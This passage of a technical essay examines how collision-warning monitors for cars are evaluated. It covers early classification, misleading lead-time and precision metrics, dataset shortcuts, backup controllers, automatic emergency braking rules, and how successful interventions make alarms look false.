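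They took two recordings from the dataset of actors drawing a gun or pointing a finger and searched unrelated data for similar curves. Eye movements, insect behaviour and a smoothed random walk all contained curves closer to one recording than the other recording was. They also placed the gestures between long stretches of random data and ran a published early classifier on the result. The classifier produced thousands of false positives for every correct detection.

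Achenchabe and colleagues replied in 2021 that early classifiers learn from ambiguous examples. If "cat" often turns into "catalog" in the training data, a trained system waits for more sound before it decides. They also objected that early classification labels a whole series with a beginning and an end, so searching for words in running speech is a different task. They argued that animals face the same trade-off, since fleeing at every noise wastes energy and waiting until the predator is in full view gets them eaten. But they listed data streams and decisions that a system can later revoke as open challenges, which concedes much of the practical point. Their 2022 method addressed data streams, where recordings have no set end.

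Part of the objection does not apply to driving. Wu and colleagues exempt systems that monitor the level of a quantity instead of the shape of a curve, such as an alarm that sounds when a boiler's pressure nears its limit. Time-to-collision and the braking needed to avoid an impact are such quantities. There is a physical limit to how late a car approaching a stationary lorry can brake and still stop in time, whatever happened earlier in the drive.

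A model that predicts collisions from video also outputs a level, but it must recognise patterns to compute that level, so it can still have the prefix, inclusion and homophone problems. A pedestrian who walks to the kerb and stops is an example of the prefix problem. Hard braking in a queue is an example of the inclusion problem, because it is part of many crashes but happens far more often without a crash. A plastic bag drifting across the lane may look like a small animal to the model, which would be an example of the homophone problem.

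The advice to wait works when delay does little harm, so it is of limited use in a car. A driver who needs 2.6 seconds to stop cannot wait two seconds to see whether the pedestrian will step off the kerb. The fastest accidents in the collection of Moura and colleagues leave no time to wait at all. In these cases the monitor has to act on ambiguous evidence or miss the crash, and which is better depends on the penalties M and F.

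A classifier also learns to wait only for ambiguities that its training data contains. A system trained only on "cat" and "dog" won't learn to wait after "cat" in case the word is "catalog". In driving, the equivalent of "catalog" is an approach, merge or hard stop that ends without a crash. The normal clips in Nexar's public collection include some of these cases. But at the SHRP 2 rate, a monitor processes about 3,550 trips for every crash, and each trip can contain many such moments.

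## Testing whether warnings are early or merely frequent

Engineers choose one alarm threshold for a car, but most dashcam papers report results averaged over many thresholds. These averages can make a monitor that raises alarms too often look like one that warns early.

### Average precision and mean time-to-accident

*Average precision*, or AP, is the usual measure of accuracy. Researchers lower the threshold step by step, record precision P and recall R at each step, and compute

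AP = Σ (R_n − R_(n−1)) P_n

Suppose two crash clips score 0.9 and 0.6, and two safe clips score 0.8 and 0.3. At a threshold of 0.9, the monitor catches half the crashes with 100% precision. To catch the other half, the threshold has to drop to 0.6, where precision is 67%. The average precision (AP) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.83. AP figures from different papers may not be comparable. Moura and colleagues compute AP from one score per clip, while *STAGNet* (2025), a paper on a dashcam model, counts individual frames.

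*Mean time-to-accident* (mTTA) is the usual measure of earliness. For each crash, the lead time runs from the first frame whose score reaches the threshold to the start of the accident. *VAGNet* uses this definition, and *STAGNet* averages the result over all thresholds, including impractical ones. If a score stays at 0.4 for four seconds and then jumps to 0.9 for the last half-second before the crash, a threshold of 0.5 gives the driver half a second of warning. But every threshold below 0.4 gives 4.5 seconds, so the average over thresholds from 0 to 0.9 is 2.3 seconds.

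### A monitor that always alarms

A hypothetical monitor that gives every frame a score of 1 would have perfect recall on DAD, the oldest of the common dashcam collections. Each DAD clip lasts five seconds and each accident starts at frame 90, which is 4.5 seconds in, so the monitor would also have a lead time of 4.5 seconds, the longest possible. Only its AP would show that it doesn't distinguish crash clips from other clips. When all clips have identical scores, AP equals the share of crash clips, which is 35% in DAD's test set.

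A less extreme monitor can do almost as well. In clips that start ten seconds before a crash, a monitor that receives no video and sounds at random, once every ten seconds on average, would sound before 63% of the crashes, with a mean lead time of 5.8 seconds.

Guan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Enhanced Dual-Branch Model for Efficient and Interpretable Accident Anticipation*, warn that a long lead time can come from indiscriminate alarms and means little without the average precision (AP). Their comparison on DAD shows how much lead time and AP trade off by listing several models twice, once with results chosen to balance accuracy and earliness and once with the best AP.

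| Model | AP, balanced | Lead time, balanced | AP, most accurate | Lead time, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UString | 54% | 3.53 s | 68% | 1.63 s |
| DSTA | 56% | 3.66 s | 72% | 1.52 s |
| AccNet | 61% | 3.58 s | 70% | 1.73 s |
| GSC | 60% | 2.55 s | 69% | 1.33 s |

Papers can therefore report a lead time of either 3.7 or 1.5 seconds for the same model. The more accurate results are also close to the human median of 1.7 seconds.

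Guan and colleagues report an AP of 87.7% and a lead time of 4.47 seconds. Since the limit is 4.5 seconds, nearly every alarm behind that average must have come in the first frame or two of the clip. Yet in their example crash, the score starts just below the alarm threshold and crosses it only when a motorcycle overtakes and a car changes lanes. The average lead time probably reflects low thresholds more than the alarm a driver would hear. A simple check would be to score the first frame of each clip on its own. If that gave nearly the same AP, the model would be detecting something about the clips other than a developing accident.

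Some published lead times look impossibly long. In CCD, another collection of five-second clips, the accident falls at a random point in the last two seconds, so even a monitor that always alarms should average about four seconds of lead time. The same comparison lists 4.59 seconds for one model and 4.94 for another. Either the original papers computed lead time differently or the figures are wrong.

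### Counting only from the onset

*Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* proposed a stricter calculation in October 2025. It counts an alarm only if it comes after the annotated onset of the anomaly, gives a missed crash a lead time of zero, and averages only over thresholds with a false alarm rate of at most 10%. A made-up example with four crashes at a single threshold shows the effect of the first two changes.

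| Onset before crash | Alarms before crash | Usual lead time | Corrected lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 6.0 s and 1.2 s | 6.0 s | 1.2 s |
| 1.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 1.8 s | 4.0 s | 4.0 s | 0 |
| 2.5 s | None | Left out | 0 |

The usual mean lead time is 3.7 seconds, and the corrected mean is 0.55 seconds. The limit on false alarms is still necessary. Without it, a monitor that always alarms would be credited with the full interval from onset to crash, which averages 1.86 seconds in CAP and 1.66 seconds in DADA, the study's other collection.

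The onset is still a matter of opinion, as the paper proposing the rule acknowledges. Of its four example crashes, it describes two onsets as marked too early and one as marked too late. Recomputing the results with every onset moved half a second earlier, and again with every onset half a second later, would show how much they depend on the annotators.

The rule also assumes that no machine can detect danger before a person watching the video can. That may be true of today's dashcam models, but a car with radar can measure closing speeds that are hard to judge by eye. If a monitor could predict crashes three seconds ahead, the rule would count its best warnings as errors.

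Separate recordings of safe driving avoid the problem. If a monitor often alarms three seconds before crashes but rarely alarms in comparable safe traffic, its early alarms are informative, regardless of what the annotators marked. The onset rule is a sensible default when a dataset has few safe recordings, but it should not be the only test.

*Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation*, from September 2026, reports lead times of 1.13 seconds on CAP and 1.07 on DADA at the 10% limit, up from 0.86 and 0.88. Its plain baseline model already had a lead time of 1.11 seconds on CAP, even though its average recall was slightly lower than in the 2025 study (0.419 against 0.429). The newer paper describes lead time as starting at the "first significant prediction peak" after the onset, whereas the older one starts at the first frame above the threshold, so at least part of the gain may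 come from the change in definition.

### Combined scores

The same 2026 paper argues that AUC and lead time cover only short stretches of each video, so a model can raise its score long before the onset without losing marks. It proposes a *separation score*,

s = (1 − average score before onset + average score after onset) / 2

which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for one that always alarms or never does. On CAP, the paper's model scored 0.724 and its baseline 0.694. The gain came from quieter scores before the onset, which averaged 0.34 instead of 0.42.

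The separation score is useful for comparing whole risk curves, but it is a poor guide to alarm performance. A monitor that always gives 0.4 before the onset and 0.6 after it scores only 0.6, even though a threshold of 0.5 would separate the two periods perfectly. Averaging also hides brief spikes. One high-scoring frame a minute hardly changes the average, but it could set off 60 false alarms an hour.

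Wang and colleagues combine four quantities into a single utility score:

utility = (M × R × P × U)^(1/4)

M is AP averaged over several lead times, R is recall measured per video, P is precision measured per one-second step, and U is the mean lead time as a share of a target, capped at 1. The score multiplies its parts so that a failure in any one lowers the total. The paper's alerting system scored 0.488, and the open version of BADAS scored 0.475.

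A monitor that always alarms would do about as well. The reported precision, F1 score and balanced accuracy imply that an alert was due in about 12% of the steps, so this monitor would have a precision of 0.12 and a recall of 1. If its ranking score were 0.50, about the same as all six tested systems, and it received full credit for lead time, its utility would be 0.49. With 90% of the lead-time credit, its utility would be 0.48. This is largely because the utility formula takes a fourth root, so halving the precision lowers the result by only 16%.

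Their second-by-second results are more informative than the combined score. BADAS raised an alarm in 88% of the dangerous videos, but an alert was due in only 18% of the steps it flagged. These results may be partly unfair to BADAS, because the test includes older collections in which many accidents don't involve the ego vehicle, and BADAS learned to ignore such accidents. But the researchers' own system had a precision of only 19%, and the reported figures imply that it flagged about 40% of the steps in which no alert was due. A separate module then converts the flagged steps into a smaller number of driver alerts.

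### Foresight or false alarm

The October 2025 BADAS comparison has the same problem. These are its results on Nexar's test clips, half of which lead to a collision or near-collision.

| Model | AP | AUC | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSTA | 0.53 | 0.54 | 9.8 s |
| UString | 0.48 | 0.48 | 9.1 s |
| Camera-based collision warning | 0.58 | 0.64 | 8.7 s |
| BADAS, 1,500 training videos | 0.86 | 0.88 | 4.9 s |
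| BADAS, 40,000 training videos | 0.91 | 0.91 | 3.9 s |

Goldshmidt and colleagues call the lead times of 9 to 10 seconds for DSTA and UString physically implausible. The clips last only about ten seconds, so both models must usually have raised the alarm within the first second or two. Their AP and AUC are close to chance, which means they gave safe clips much the same scores as crash clips, so the early alarms did not come from predicting the crashes.

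BADAS is harder to judge because it clearly separates dangerous clips from safe ones, but its lead times are more than twice as long as those of trained human observers. Training on more data improved its accuracy and shortened its lead time by a second, as one would expect if some of the early alarms had been false. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, the open version's median lead time was 3.0 seconds, compared with 6.2 for UString and 7.5 for DSTA. Goldshmidt and colleagues accept that all the methods predict too early to some degree, and that drivers would experience those predictions as false alerts.

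By a rough calculation, chance alarms could explain about half of the two-second gap in mean lead time between the model and people. In the experiment that compared prediction windows, the version with a 1.5-second window flagged about 26% of safe clips and had a mean lead time of 3.9 seconds. If the same share of crash clips set off a chance alarm at a random point before the danger became visible, those alarms would come about 6 seconds before the crash on average in a ten-second clip. If all the other alarms came at the human average of 1.8 seconds, the overall mean would be about 2.9 seconds, roughly halfway to the model's 3.9. The calculation assumes that the lead time and the false-alarm rate come from the same alarm threshold, which may not be so.

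The model may have gained the remaining second by predicting the crash itself, or by giving higher scores to busy traffic, where crashes tend to happen. Those higher scores are useful information about risk, but a driver who got an alarm at every crowded junction would soon ignore the alarms.

Researchers could answer much of this question with data they already have. They could compare how often alarms start at each time before a crash with how often they start in similar safe driving. If a monitor starts an alarm in 2% of ordinary seconds and in 6% of the seconds between five and two seconds before a crash, about a third of those early alarms are due to chance. Researchers could also give each safe clip an invented crash time and compute its "lead time" in the usual way, which would show how much lead time a monitor can get without foresight.

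Checking what triggered the early alarms would also help. *Beyond the Beep* describes a way to map which parts of the picture most affect the score. For BADAS-2.0, the most influential point lay inside the marked danger area in 52% of 1,894 dangerous clips, compared with 11.5% for a random point. The same method, applied to alarms three or four seconds before impact, could show whether the model was already responding to the vehicle that later hit the car. In a simulator, engineers can also rerun the drive without that vehicle, and if the alarm still sounds at the same moment, it was not a warning about the crash.

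### The Nexar challenge

The public competition that Moura and colleagues organised avoids the problem by fixing the lead time in advance. Its test set has 1,344 clips of about ten seconds, cut from 568 videos. Clips from dangerous videos end 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event, so the impact is never in the picture. A model gives each clip one score, and the organisers compute AP separately for the three endings and average the results:

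mAP = (AP at 0.5 s + AP at 1.0 s + AP at 1.5 s) / 3

A model gains nothing by alarming early in the clip, because only its final answer for each clip counts.

Safe videos have no event to count back from, so the organisers assigned each one an artificial event time. They took the middle of the video, where real events also tend to fall, and added random variation. They also assigned artificial alert times with the same distribution as the real ones. Otherwise, safe clips might have come from a different part of the recording than clips with real events, and a model could have learned to recognise a clip's position instead of danger.

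The three AP values do not cover the same crashes. A dangerous video supplies a clip ending 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event only if the annotated alert came earlier than that, so accidents that develop very quickly appear only in the half-second group. This probably explains why BADAS-2.0 had a higher AP at one second (0.957) than at half a second (0.943) in *Beyond the Beep*. Predicting further ahead should be harder, but the one-second group excludes the most difficult crashes. A fairer comparison would use only videos that supply all three clips.

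The challenge measures how well a model recognises danger at a given distance from a crash. It doesn't measure lead time, because the design can't show when a monitor in a moving car would first sound. It also can't show how often the monitor would sound on an ordinary trip. Several clips can come from one video, so the results are less certain than they would be with 1,344 independent clips.

### Clues that give the answer away

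The simplest mistake is to leave the crash in the clip, which rewards a model for recognising the impact. DAD clips continue for half a second after the accident starts, and those in the difficult-situations test of *Beyond the Beep* continue for three seconds. A model that benefits from this has much lower recall before the impact than at it. On DADA, the model in *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* had an average recall of 79% at the crash, 57% half a second to a second earlier, and 14% a second before that. The paper rightly reports these figures separately. When a paper gives only one figure, other researchers can cut the clips half a second before contact and score the model again.

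Clip length can reveal the label too. For two collections with no safe videos, Goldshmidt and colleagues made safe clips from the first four seconds of crash videos. This keeps the camera and road the same, but the safe clips are all short and come from the start of a recording. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of independent two-second windows will flag about 10% of four-second clips and 23% of ten-second clips, so longer crash clips would look more dangerous even if the monitor had learned nothing. Cutting all clips to the same length removes this bias.

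A fixed crash position affects timing more than accuracy. A monitor that sounds at frame 50 of every DAD clip would have a lead time of exactly two seconds. A model with memory could learn the same timing and produce a smoothly rising score that looks like growing danger. Starting the clips at random points would reveal this, because the alarm would still sound at the same frame even when the crash had moved. A good check for both clip length and crash position is to train a classifier on only the clip's length and the frame number, and confirm that it does no better than chance.

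Differences between video sources can be an even stronger clue. In CCD, the crash clips come from YouTube and the safe ones from BDD100K, a driving dataset. A model could tell them apart from the first frame by image quality, camera position or compression. This would explain both the AP of 99% or more that most models reach on CCD and the lead times close to the limit, though nobody has shown that it is the cause. Researchers can test for it by training a classifier on single frames from the start of each clip, or by drawing crashes and safe drives from the same cameras.

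Even when both classes come from the same cameras, clips from one drive can end up in both the training and test data. The model may then recognise the street or the dashboard. *STAGNet* uses five-fold cross-validation to reduce the effect of a lucky split, but this doesn't prevent the overlap unless all clips from one drive stay in the same fold. Zhou keeps them together when testing what a network's layers have learned. Clips from the same vehicle or driver should stay together as well.

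Testing a model on a collection it was not trained on is stricter. The September 2026 model, trained on CAP, did slightly better on DADA than a version trained on DADA. But CAP and DADA are parts of one larger collection drawn from existing datasets and video websites, so they may share cameras or even videos. On Nexar, the CAP-trained model's average recall at the 10% limit was 0.36, compared with 0.51 for the version adapted to Nexar. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* calls this a slight drop, which seems to understate it.

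Tests on familiar cameras can also hide large differences between models. Goldshmidt and colleagues compared how well BADAS-3.0 and a much larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, predict a car's path. On recordings from a camera setup that both models had trained on, the average error was 0.93 metres for BADAS-3.0 and 0.96 metres for Alpamayo 2 Super. Across five collections, it was 0.95 metres for BADAS-3.0 and 1.69 metres for Alpamayo 2 Super.

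### From test clips to hours of driving

Having too many crashes in a test set inflates AP. In the BADAS comparison on DoTA, 327 of the 367 clips were crashes, so a monitor that always alarms would have an AP of 0.89. UString had 0.90, DSTA 0.92 and the larger BADAS 0.95. Their AUC values were much less impressive at 0.54, 0.55 and 0.72, where chance is always 0.5. An AP is therefore best compared with the share of positives in the test set.

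A balanced test also inflates precision. The BADAS version with the 1.5-second window has 79% precision, but this would drop to 3.6% if only one clip in 100 preceded a crash.

Rates per clip also make false alarms seem rarer than rates per hour do, since a false alarm on 1% of ten-second clips can mean 3.6 an hour. To measure the hourly rate, researchers should run the monitor on continuous drives and count separate alarms. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once per 100 hours, a monitor has to run for about 300 hours without one.

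### What a credible report should give

- The number of crashes, the hours of safe driving, and the source of each
- The alarm threshold, and the data used to choose it, which should not be the test data
- False alarms per hour of continuous ordinary driving at that threshold, with a margin of error
- Recall at fixed times before impact, such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, counting every crash
- The median and spread of lead times at the same threshold, with misses as zero and processing time subtracted
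- The "lead time" that the same calculation gives for safe drives with invented crash times
- The results of a monitor that always alarms and of a classifier that has only clip length and position
- Results on drives from vehicles and cameras that were not in the training data

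## Connecting the alarm to braking or a human takeover

An alarm prevents a crash only if the driver or the car responds in time, and the response can matter as much as the alarm. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) connected a monitor to a backup controller that takes over a simulated car when the monitor detects danger. With a basic backup controller, one driving system had 12.3 collisions per kilometre on ten difficult routes. With the same monitor and a controller that also steered around obstacles and slowed for every road user on a collision course, the system had no collisions.

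### Five responses compared

The table applies the earlier stopping calculation to a car travelling at 54 km/h towards a stationary obstacle. It uses the same delays, 0.2 seconds for automatic responses and 1.5 seconds for an attentive driver, and the same hard braking rate of 7 m/s². Gentle braking is 2 m/s².

| Response | Lead time needed | Harm done by a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Backup controller that swerves 2 metres | 1.1 s | A sudden manoeuvre, possibly towards other traffic |
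| Emergency braking | 1.3 s | A car close behind may hit this one |
| Warning an attentive driver | 2.6 s | Distraction, and less trust in the next warning |
| Gentle braking to a stop | 4.0 s | A short delay |
| Safe stop at the roadside | About 8 s, plus any lane change | A stationary car, perhaps in a dangerous place |

The time needed for swerving is based on a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² and free space beside the obstacle. It stays the same at higher speeds, while the time needed for braking increases.

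A false alarm that triggers emergency braking can cause a rear-end crash. Suppose another car follows 15 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver also takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car brakes hard to a stop, the second hits it at about 37 km/h. If the first car releases its brakes after half a second, the gap is still more than 10 metres when the second driver reacts. A monitor that keeps checking the danger while the car brakes can therefore limit the harm from false alarms.

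A car can also start with a mild response and strengthen it as the evidence grows. Half a second of gentle braking slows the car by only 1 m/s, but it shortens a later emergency stop by about two metres. Each response therefore needs its own alarm threshold.

### Warning a driver

The 1.5-second reaction time suits a driver who is watching the road. The operator in Tempe was looking down until about a second before the impact. A driver who is looking down has to look up, understand the situation and choose a response before braking or steering. If that takes four seconds instead of 1.5, the car in the table needs 5.1 seconds of warning, much more than the dashcam models give when their false alarms are limited.

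An earlier project aimed for warnings of about that length. *TUM develops AI-enabled early warning system for self-driving cars* (James, 2021) describes a system that the Technical University of Munich developed and tested with BMW. The researchers trained a recurrent network on about 2,500 situations in which the driver had to take over from a BMW self-driving test car on public roads. The network used sensor data and the car's own state, including its speed and steering angle. The system predicted potentially critical situations up to seven seconds ahead with an accuracy of over 85%.

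The network predicted handovers to the driver, not crashes. In some handovers the car asked for help, and in others the driver chose to step in for safety. The network could therefore learn what makes test drivers cautious as well as what makes the software fail. Its predictions are useful for deciding when a driver should pay attention, but the handover label does not show whether the car would have crashed without the driver.

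Seven seconds of warning would give a distracted driver a real chance to respond. But if the system misjudged 15% of ordinary situations and 15% of critical ones, and one seven-second stretch in 1,000 led to a handover, more than 99% of its warnings would be false alarms.

Drivers may stop responding to a monitor that often gives false alarms. Suppose one monitor warns before 90% of crashes, but drivers act on only 40% of its alarms because so many are false. It can prevent at most 36% of crashes. A stricter monitor that warns before only 60% of crashes, but whose alarms drivers act on 80% of the time, can prevent at most 48%. These response rates are invented, and tests on recorded video cannot measure real ones because no driver hears the alarm. Engineers need trials that measure how quickly and how often drivers respond when they receive both correct and false alarms over many drives.

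### Predicting collisions from the car's own plan

A self-driving car doesn't need to wait for a driver, and its planning software may already contain signs that its plan is unsafe. An *end-to-end planner* is a neural network that turns sensor data into a path for the car, with all its parts trained together. *CATPlan* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a small collision monitor to two such planners, UniAD and VAD. The results below come from the paper's first version (March 2025), which has since been revised.

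The training labels come from the planner's own training procedure. A planner of this kind learns partly from an *imitation loss*, which grows as its path departs from the human driver's, and partly from a *collision loss*, which penalises paths that come too close to the recorded paths of other road users. Once the planner has finished training, the researchers store its internal features for each moment and note whether its plan incurred a collision loss. The monitor learns to predict that answer from the features:

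P(collision | plan) = monitor(features of the plan, features of other road users)

The car cannot calculate the collision loss during a drive because the loss depends on where other road users will go, which is still unknown. Instead, the monitor uses the features to estimate whether there would be a collision.

Earlier work on predicting a network's loss usually estimated its size. Xiong and colleagues predict only whether a collision occurs, because the size of their loss does not depend on speed and so does not show how severe the collision would be. The loss also penalises paths that only come too close to another road user, so some examples labelled as collisions may be near-misses.

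The planner represents its intended path as a list of numbers and each nearby road user's possible movements as another. The monitor gives more weight to the road users that matter most for the plan, combines their features with the plan's, and converts the result into a probability.

Because collisions are rare in recorded driving, the researchers divide the safe examples into several groups, combine each group with all the collision examples, train a separate monitor on each combined set and average the monitors' predictions. For the same reason, they use a *focal loss*, which multiplies the usual loss for each example by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the monitor gave to the correct answer. An example with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01 and one with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, so training concentrates on the hard cases.

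### How well the monitor detects unsafe plans

The researchers used NeuroNCAP for the main test, a simulator that turns recordings of real streets into new scenes. It places another road user ahead of the car, on a frontal collision course or approaching from the side. Collisions made up 46% of the test examples. The table gives the first version's precision at three levels of recall, and the last column can be calculated from the other figures.

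| Collisions caught | Precision | Safe plans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 8% |
| 50% | 68% | 21% |
| 70% | 59% | 41% |

The monitor had an average precision of 0.667, compared with the 0.46 expected from chance. The paper reports this as a 54.8% improvement over a rule that compares the planned path with the planner's forecasts for other road users, but that rule scored 0.431, slightly worse than chance, so beating it proves little. One likely reason the rule does so badly is that the planner already tries to avoid the paths it forecasts. The dangerous plans that remain are often those for which the forecast was wrong, and the rule relies on the same forecast.

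A better comparison is a small network that received only the plan's features, not those of the other road users. Its average precision was 0.565. The full monitor did better, which suggests that the planner's features contain information about danger that its final forecasts leave out.

On nuScenes, a collection of ordinary recorded drives, the first version caught 50% of collisions with a precision of 45.6%, or about six false alarms for every five correct ones. That is respectable for rare events, but the car never followed these plans, and other road users could not react to them. Xiong and colleagues also found that differences between driving sequences limited performance the most, so a monitor that works on familiar streets may do much worse elsewhere.

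### Braking when the monitor sounds

Xiong and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could respond to a high collision probability with emergency action or by switching to driver assistance. Detection scores do not measure whether braking after an alarm would prevent the collision, because a correct alarm may come too late. Measuring the benefit requires a *closed-loop* test, in which the car's actions change what it encounters next, and NeuroNCAP can run such tests.

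Every scenario in the simulator puts another road user in the car's way, so braking is usually the right response. A car that braked in every scenario, without any monitor, might avoid many of the collisions. Testing only on these scenarios would also miss most of the harm from needless braking, which would occur mainly in ordinary traffic. At the 50% setting in the table, the first version flagged 21% of safe plans. At two plans a second, that would be about 25 flagged plans a minute. There should be fewer on quiet roads, but a car could not brake hard anywhere near that often.

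A fairer test would mix these scenarios with many hours of normal driving, put other cars behind the test car, and count rear-end collisions as well as the collisions avoided. It would also include a comparison car that brakes just as often but at random moments, to show how much of the benefit comes from the monitor's timing.

### Predicting danger for a backup controller

A monitor does not need the planner's internal features if it extrapolates the machine's movement. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only the most recent positions and other measurements. The paper proposes using the method to trigger a fail-safe backup controller, but its experiments test only the warnings.

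Time-to-collision assumes that speed and direction stay the same. Henzinger and colleagues also use acceleration and, if needed, its rate of change. With measurements x₀, x₋₁ and x₋₂ taken τ seconds apart, the simplest version of their method estimates

velocity v = (x₀ − x₋₁)/τ

acceleration a = (x₀ − 2x₋₁ + x₋₂)/τ²

position s seconds ahead = x₀ + vs + as²/2

Including acceleration improves the estimate when a leading car brakes. In the earlier example of two cars 7.5 metres apart, time-to-collision was still 1.9 seconds half a second after the leading car started to brake. The formula with acceleration gives 0.96 seconds, which is correct if both cars keep their current accelerations.

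The researchers compared the two methods on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car. The car counted as unsafe when it came within half a metre of the track's edge. Some of its controllers followed a planned path, while others steered towards the widest gap. In the table, "Taylor" is the new method, named after the polynomials it uses, and "TTC" is time-to-collision.

| Controller and prediction window | Unsafe moments caught, Taylor | Unsafe moments caught, TTC | Safe moments flagged, Taylor | Safe moments flagged, TTC |
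|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path, 0.5 s | 99.9% | 95.4% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Planned path, 1.0 s | 99.1% | 87.0% | 9.9% | 23.6% |
| Widest gap, 0.5 s | 99.3% | 80.8% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Widest gap, 1.0 s | 99.7% | 91.1% | 26.2% | 19.8% |

For cars on a planned path, the new method caught more unsafe moments and raised fewer false alarms. If a monitor extends a car's path in a straight line, a car in a smooth bend appears to be heading for the wall. Cars that steered towards the widest gap moved less smoothly, and for them the new method caught more unsafe moments but also raised more false alarms. Even with the new method, doubling the warning window from half a second to one second increased false alarms about fivefold or more.

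A second experiment used a simulated F-16 fighter jet that had to stay within a safe range of altitudes. The new method and time-to-collision both caught every unsafe moment 1.65 seconds ahead. The paper gives their false alarm rates as 1.1% and 14%, respectively, but its counts of false alarms imply about 0.07% and 1%. In either case, the new method's rate is less than a tenth of time-to-collision's.

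Sensor noise would be a serious problem on a real car. At the racing car's rate of 100 measurements a second, a one-centimetre error in the latest position changes the estimated acceleration by 100 m/s² and moves the position predicted half a second ahead by 13 metres. Engineers would have to smooth the measurements first, which would add delay. The researchers list numerical instability as a subject for future work, along with fitting a curve to a longer series of measurements.

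### Testing a backup controller

*ARGUS* covers the step that Henzinger and colleagues leave open. Its monitor uses the steering and acceleration of the car and nearby vehicles to predict their paths over the next three seconds. It enlarges each vehicle's outline to allow for errors, and records a hazard if the outlines overlap and the predicted collision is not moving further into the future. A backup controller takes over when enough recent checks show a hazard. The normal driving software regains control after 20 checks in a row show no hazard.

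Wang, Lu and colleagues tried several takeover rules on the same ten simulated routes, with UniAD as the normal driving software. The driving score, out of 100, combines the distance completed with penalties for violations such as collisions and missed stop signs.

| Checks that must show a hazard | Takeover precision | Takeover recall | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 100% | 78.5 |
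| 4 of 5 | 67% | 100% | 83.6 |
| 5 of 5 | 57% | 67% | 68.7 |
| 8 of 10 | 60% | 50% | 64.6 |

Needless takeovers lowered the driving score only slightly. With the most sensitive rule, 70% of takeovers were needless, yet the score was only five points below the best. This may be because the backup controller keeps driving towards the destination, so a false alarm changes how the car drives without ending the trip. Missed hazards lowered the score more. However, ten routes are too few to choose a rule with confidence.

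In a larger test on 220 routes with three driving systems, *ARGUS* reduced collisions per kilometre by 51% on average. UniAD's rate fell from 10.7 to 4.9, which is still about one collision every 200 metres. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so these figures do not describe ordinary driving.

Two details make the results hard to transfer to a real car. The backup controller is set for a braking deceleration of 20 m/s², more than twice what the Volvo in Tempe could achieve, so it may treat gaps as safe when they are too short for a real road. The monitor also takes about 0.37 seconds per check, mostly to build a map of the surroundings from camera images. Four checks would take about 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds at the simulator's frame rate. That is half of the three-second prediction, which would leave about 1.5 seconds for the backup controller to stop a car that needs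 1.3 seconds to stop from 54 km/h.

### Needless braking and the rules for new cars

Ordinary cars already brake automatically, so needless braking is already a practical problem. Wang, Lu and colleagues cite a 2022 entry in the AI Incident Database that describes a multi-car pile-up in a tunnel after a Tesla braked suddenly, allegedly while in self-driving mode. A single incident shows that the harm can be serious, but regulators need to know how often such harm happens per mile.

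The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a rule in May 2024 that requires automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, on new light vehicles. The amended version, Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), includes track tests at up to 100 km/h and two tests for false activation, one where the car drives over a steel plate and one where it passes between two parked cars. The system must also alert the driver if a fault or a blocked sensor prevents it from meeting the standard.

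In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure whether and when the rule would take effect. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Despite the title, the extension was still a proposal open for public comment, so the 2029 deadline still applied in early December.

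NHTSA based the proposal on early tests of 2025 models, which had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed the delay in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the group as saying the delay "further imperils the safety of all who use our roadways".

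Every year of delay leaves some cars with weaker braking systems, but higher speeds make false alarms harder to avoid. At 100 km/h, even automatic braking needs 2.2 seconds of warning to stop before a stationary obstacle, so the system has to brake hard on less evidence.

The two false-activation tests can reveal particular faults, such as braking for a metal plate, but they cannot measure how often a system brakes needlessly on the road. Showing that needless braking occurs less than once in 100,000 miles would take about 300,000 miles of representative driving without any needless braking. Carmakers with large fleets could collect that much data quickly, if they could tell needless braking from braking that prevented a crash.

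Other countries have their own requirements. Many apply UN Regulation No. 152, a separate standard for emergency braking in cars and vans.

### When success looks like a false alarm

A successful response to an alarm prevents the crash that would have shown the alarm was correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drives would end in a crash without intervention. A monitor raises an alarm in 90 of them and in 45 of the safe drives, and automatic braking prevents 80 of the 90 crashes. The log then contains 135 alarms, only ten of which were followed by a crash.

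| | If nothing responds to the alarms | In the log with braking |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 100 | 20 |
| Alarms followed by a crash | 90 of 135 | 10 of 135 |
| Precision | 67% | 7% |
| Recall | 90% | 50% |

A better braking system would make the monitor look even worse. Retraining the monitor on this log would teach it to classify 80 dangerous situations as safe.

The accuracy figures for *ARGUS* are hard to interpret because a successful takeover prevents the violation that would show it was necessary. Wang, Lu and colleagues count a takeover as necessary if a violation follows within three seconds, and report 64% precision and 94% recall on the larger set of routes. If these figures come from drives in which the backup controller was active, the takeovers counted as necessary are the ones that failed. If they come from drives without it, the calculation makes sense, but the paper does not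 explain how the researchers matched those drives to the ones with takeovers. The drop in collisions is therefore more reliable evidence than the precision.

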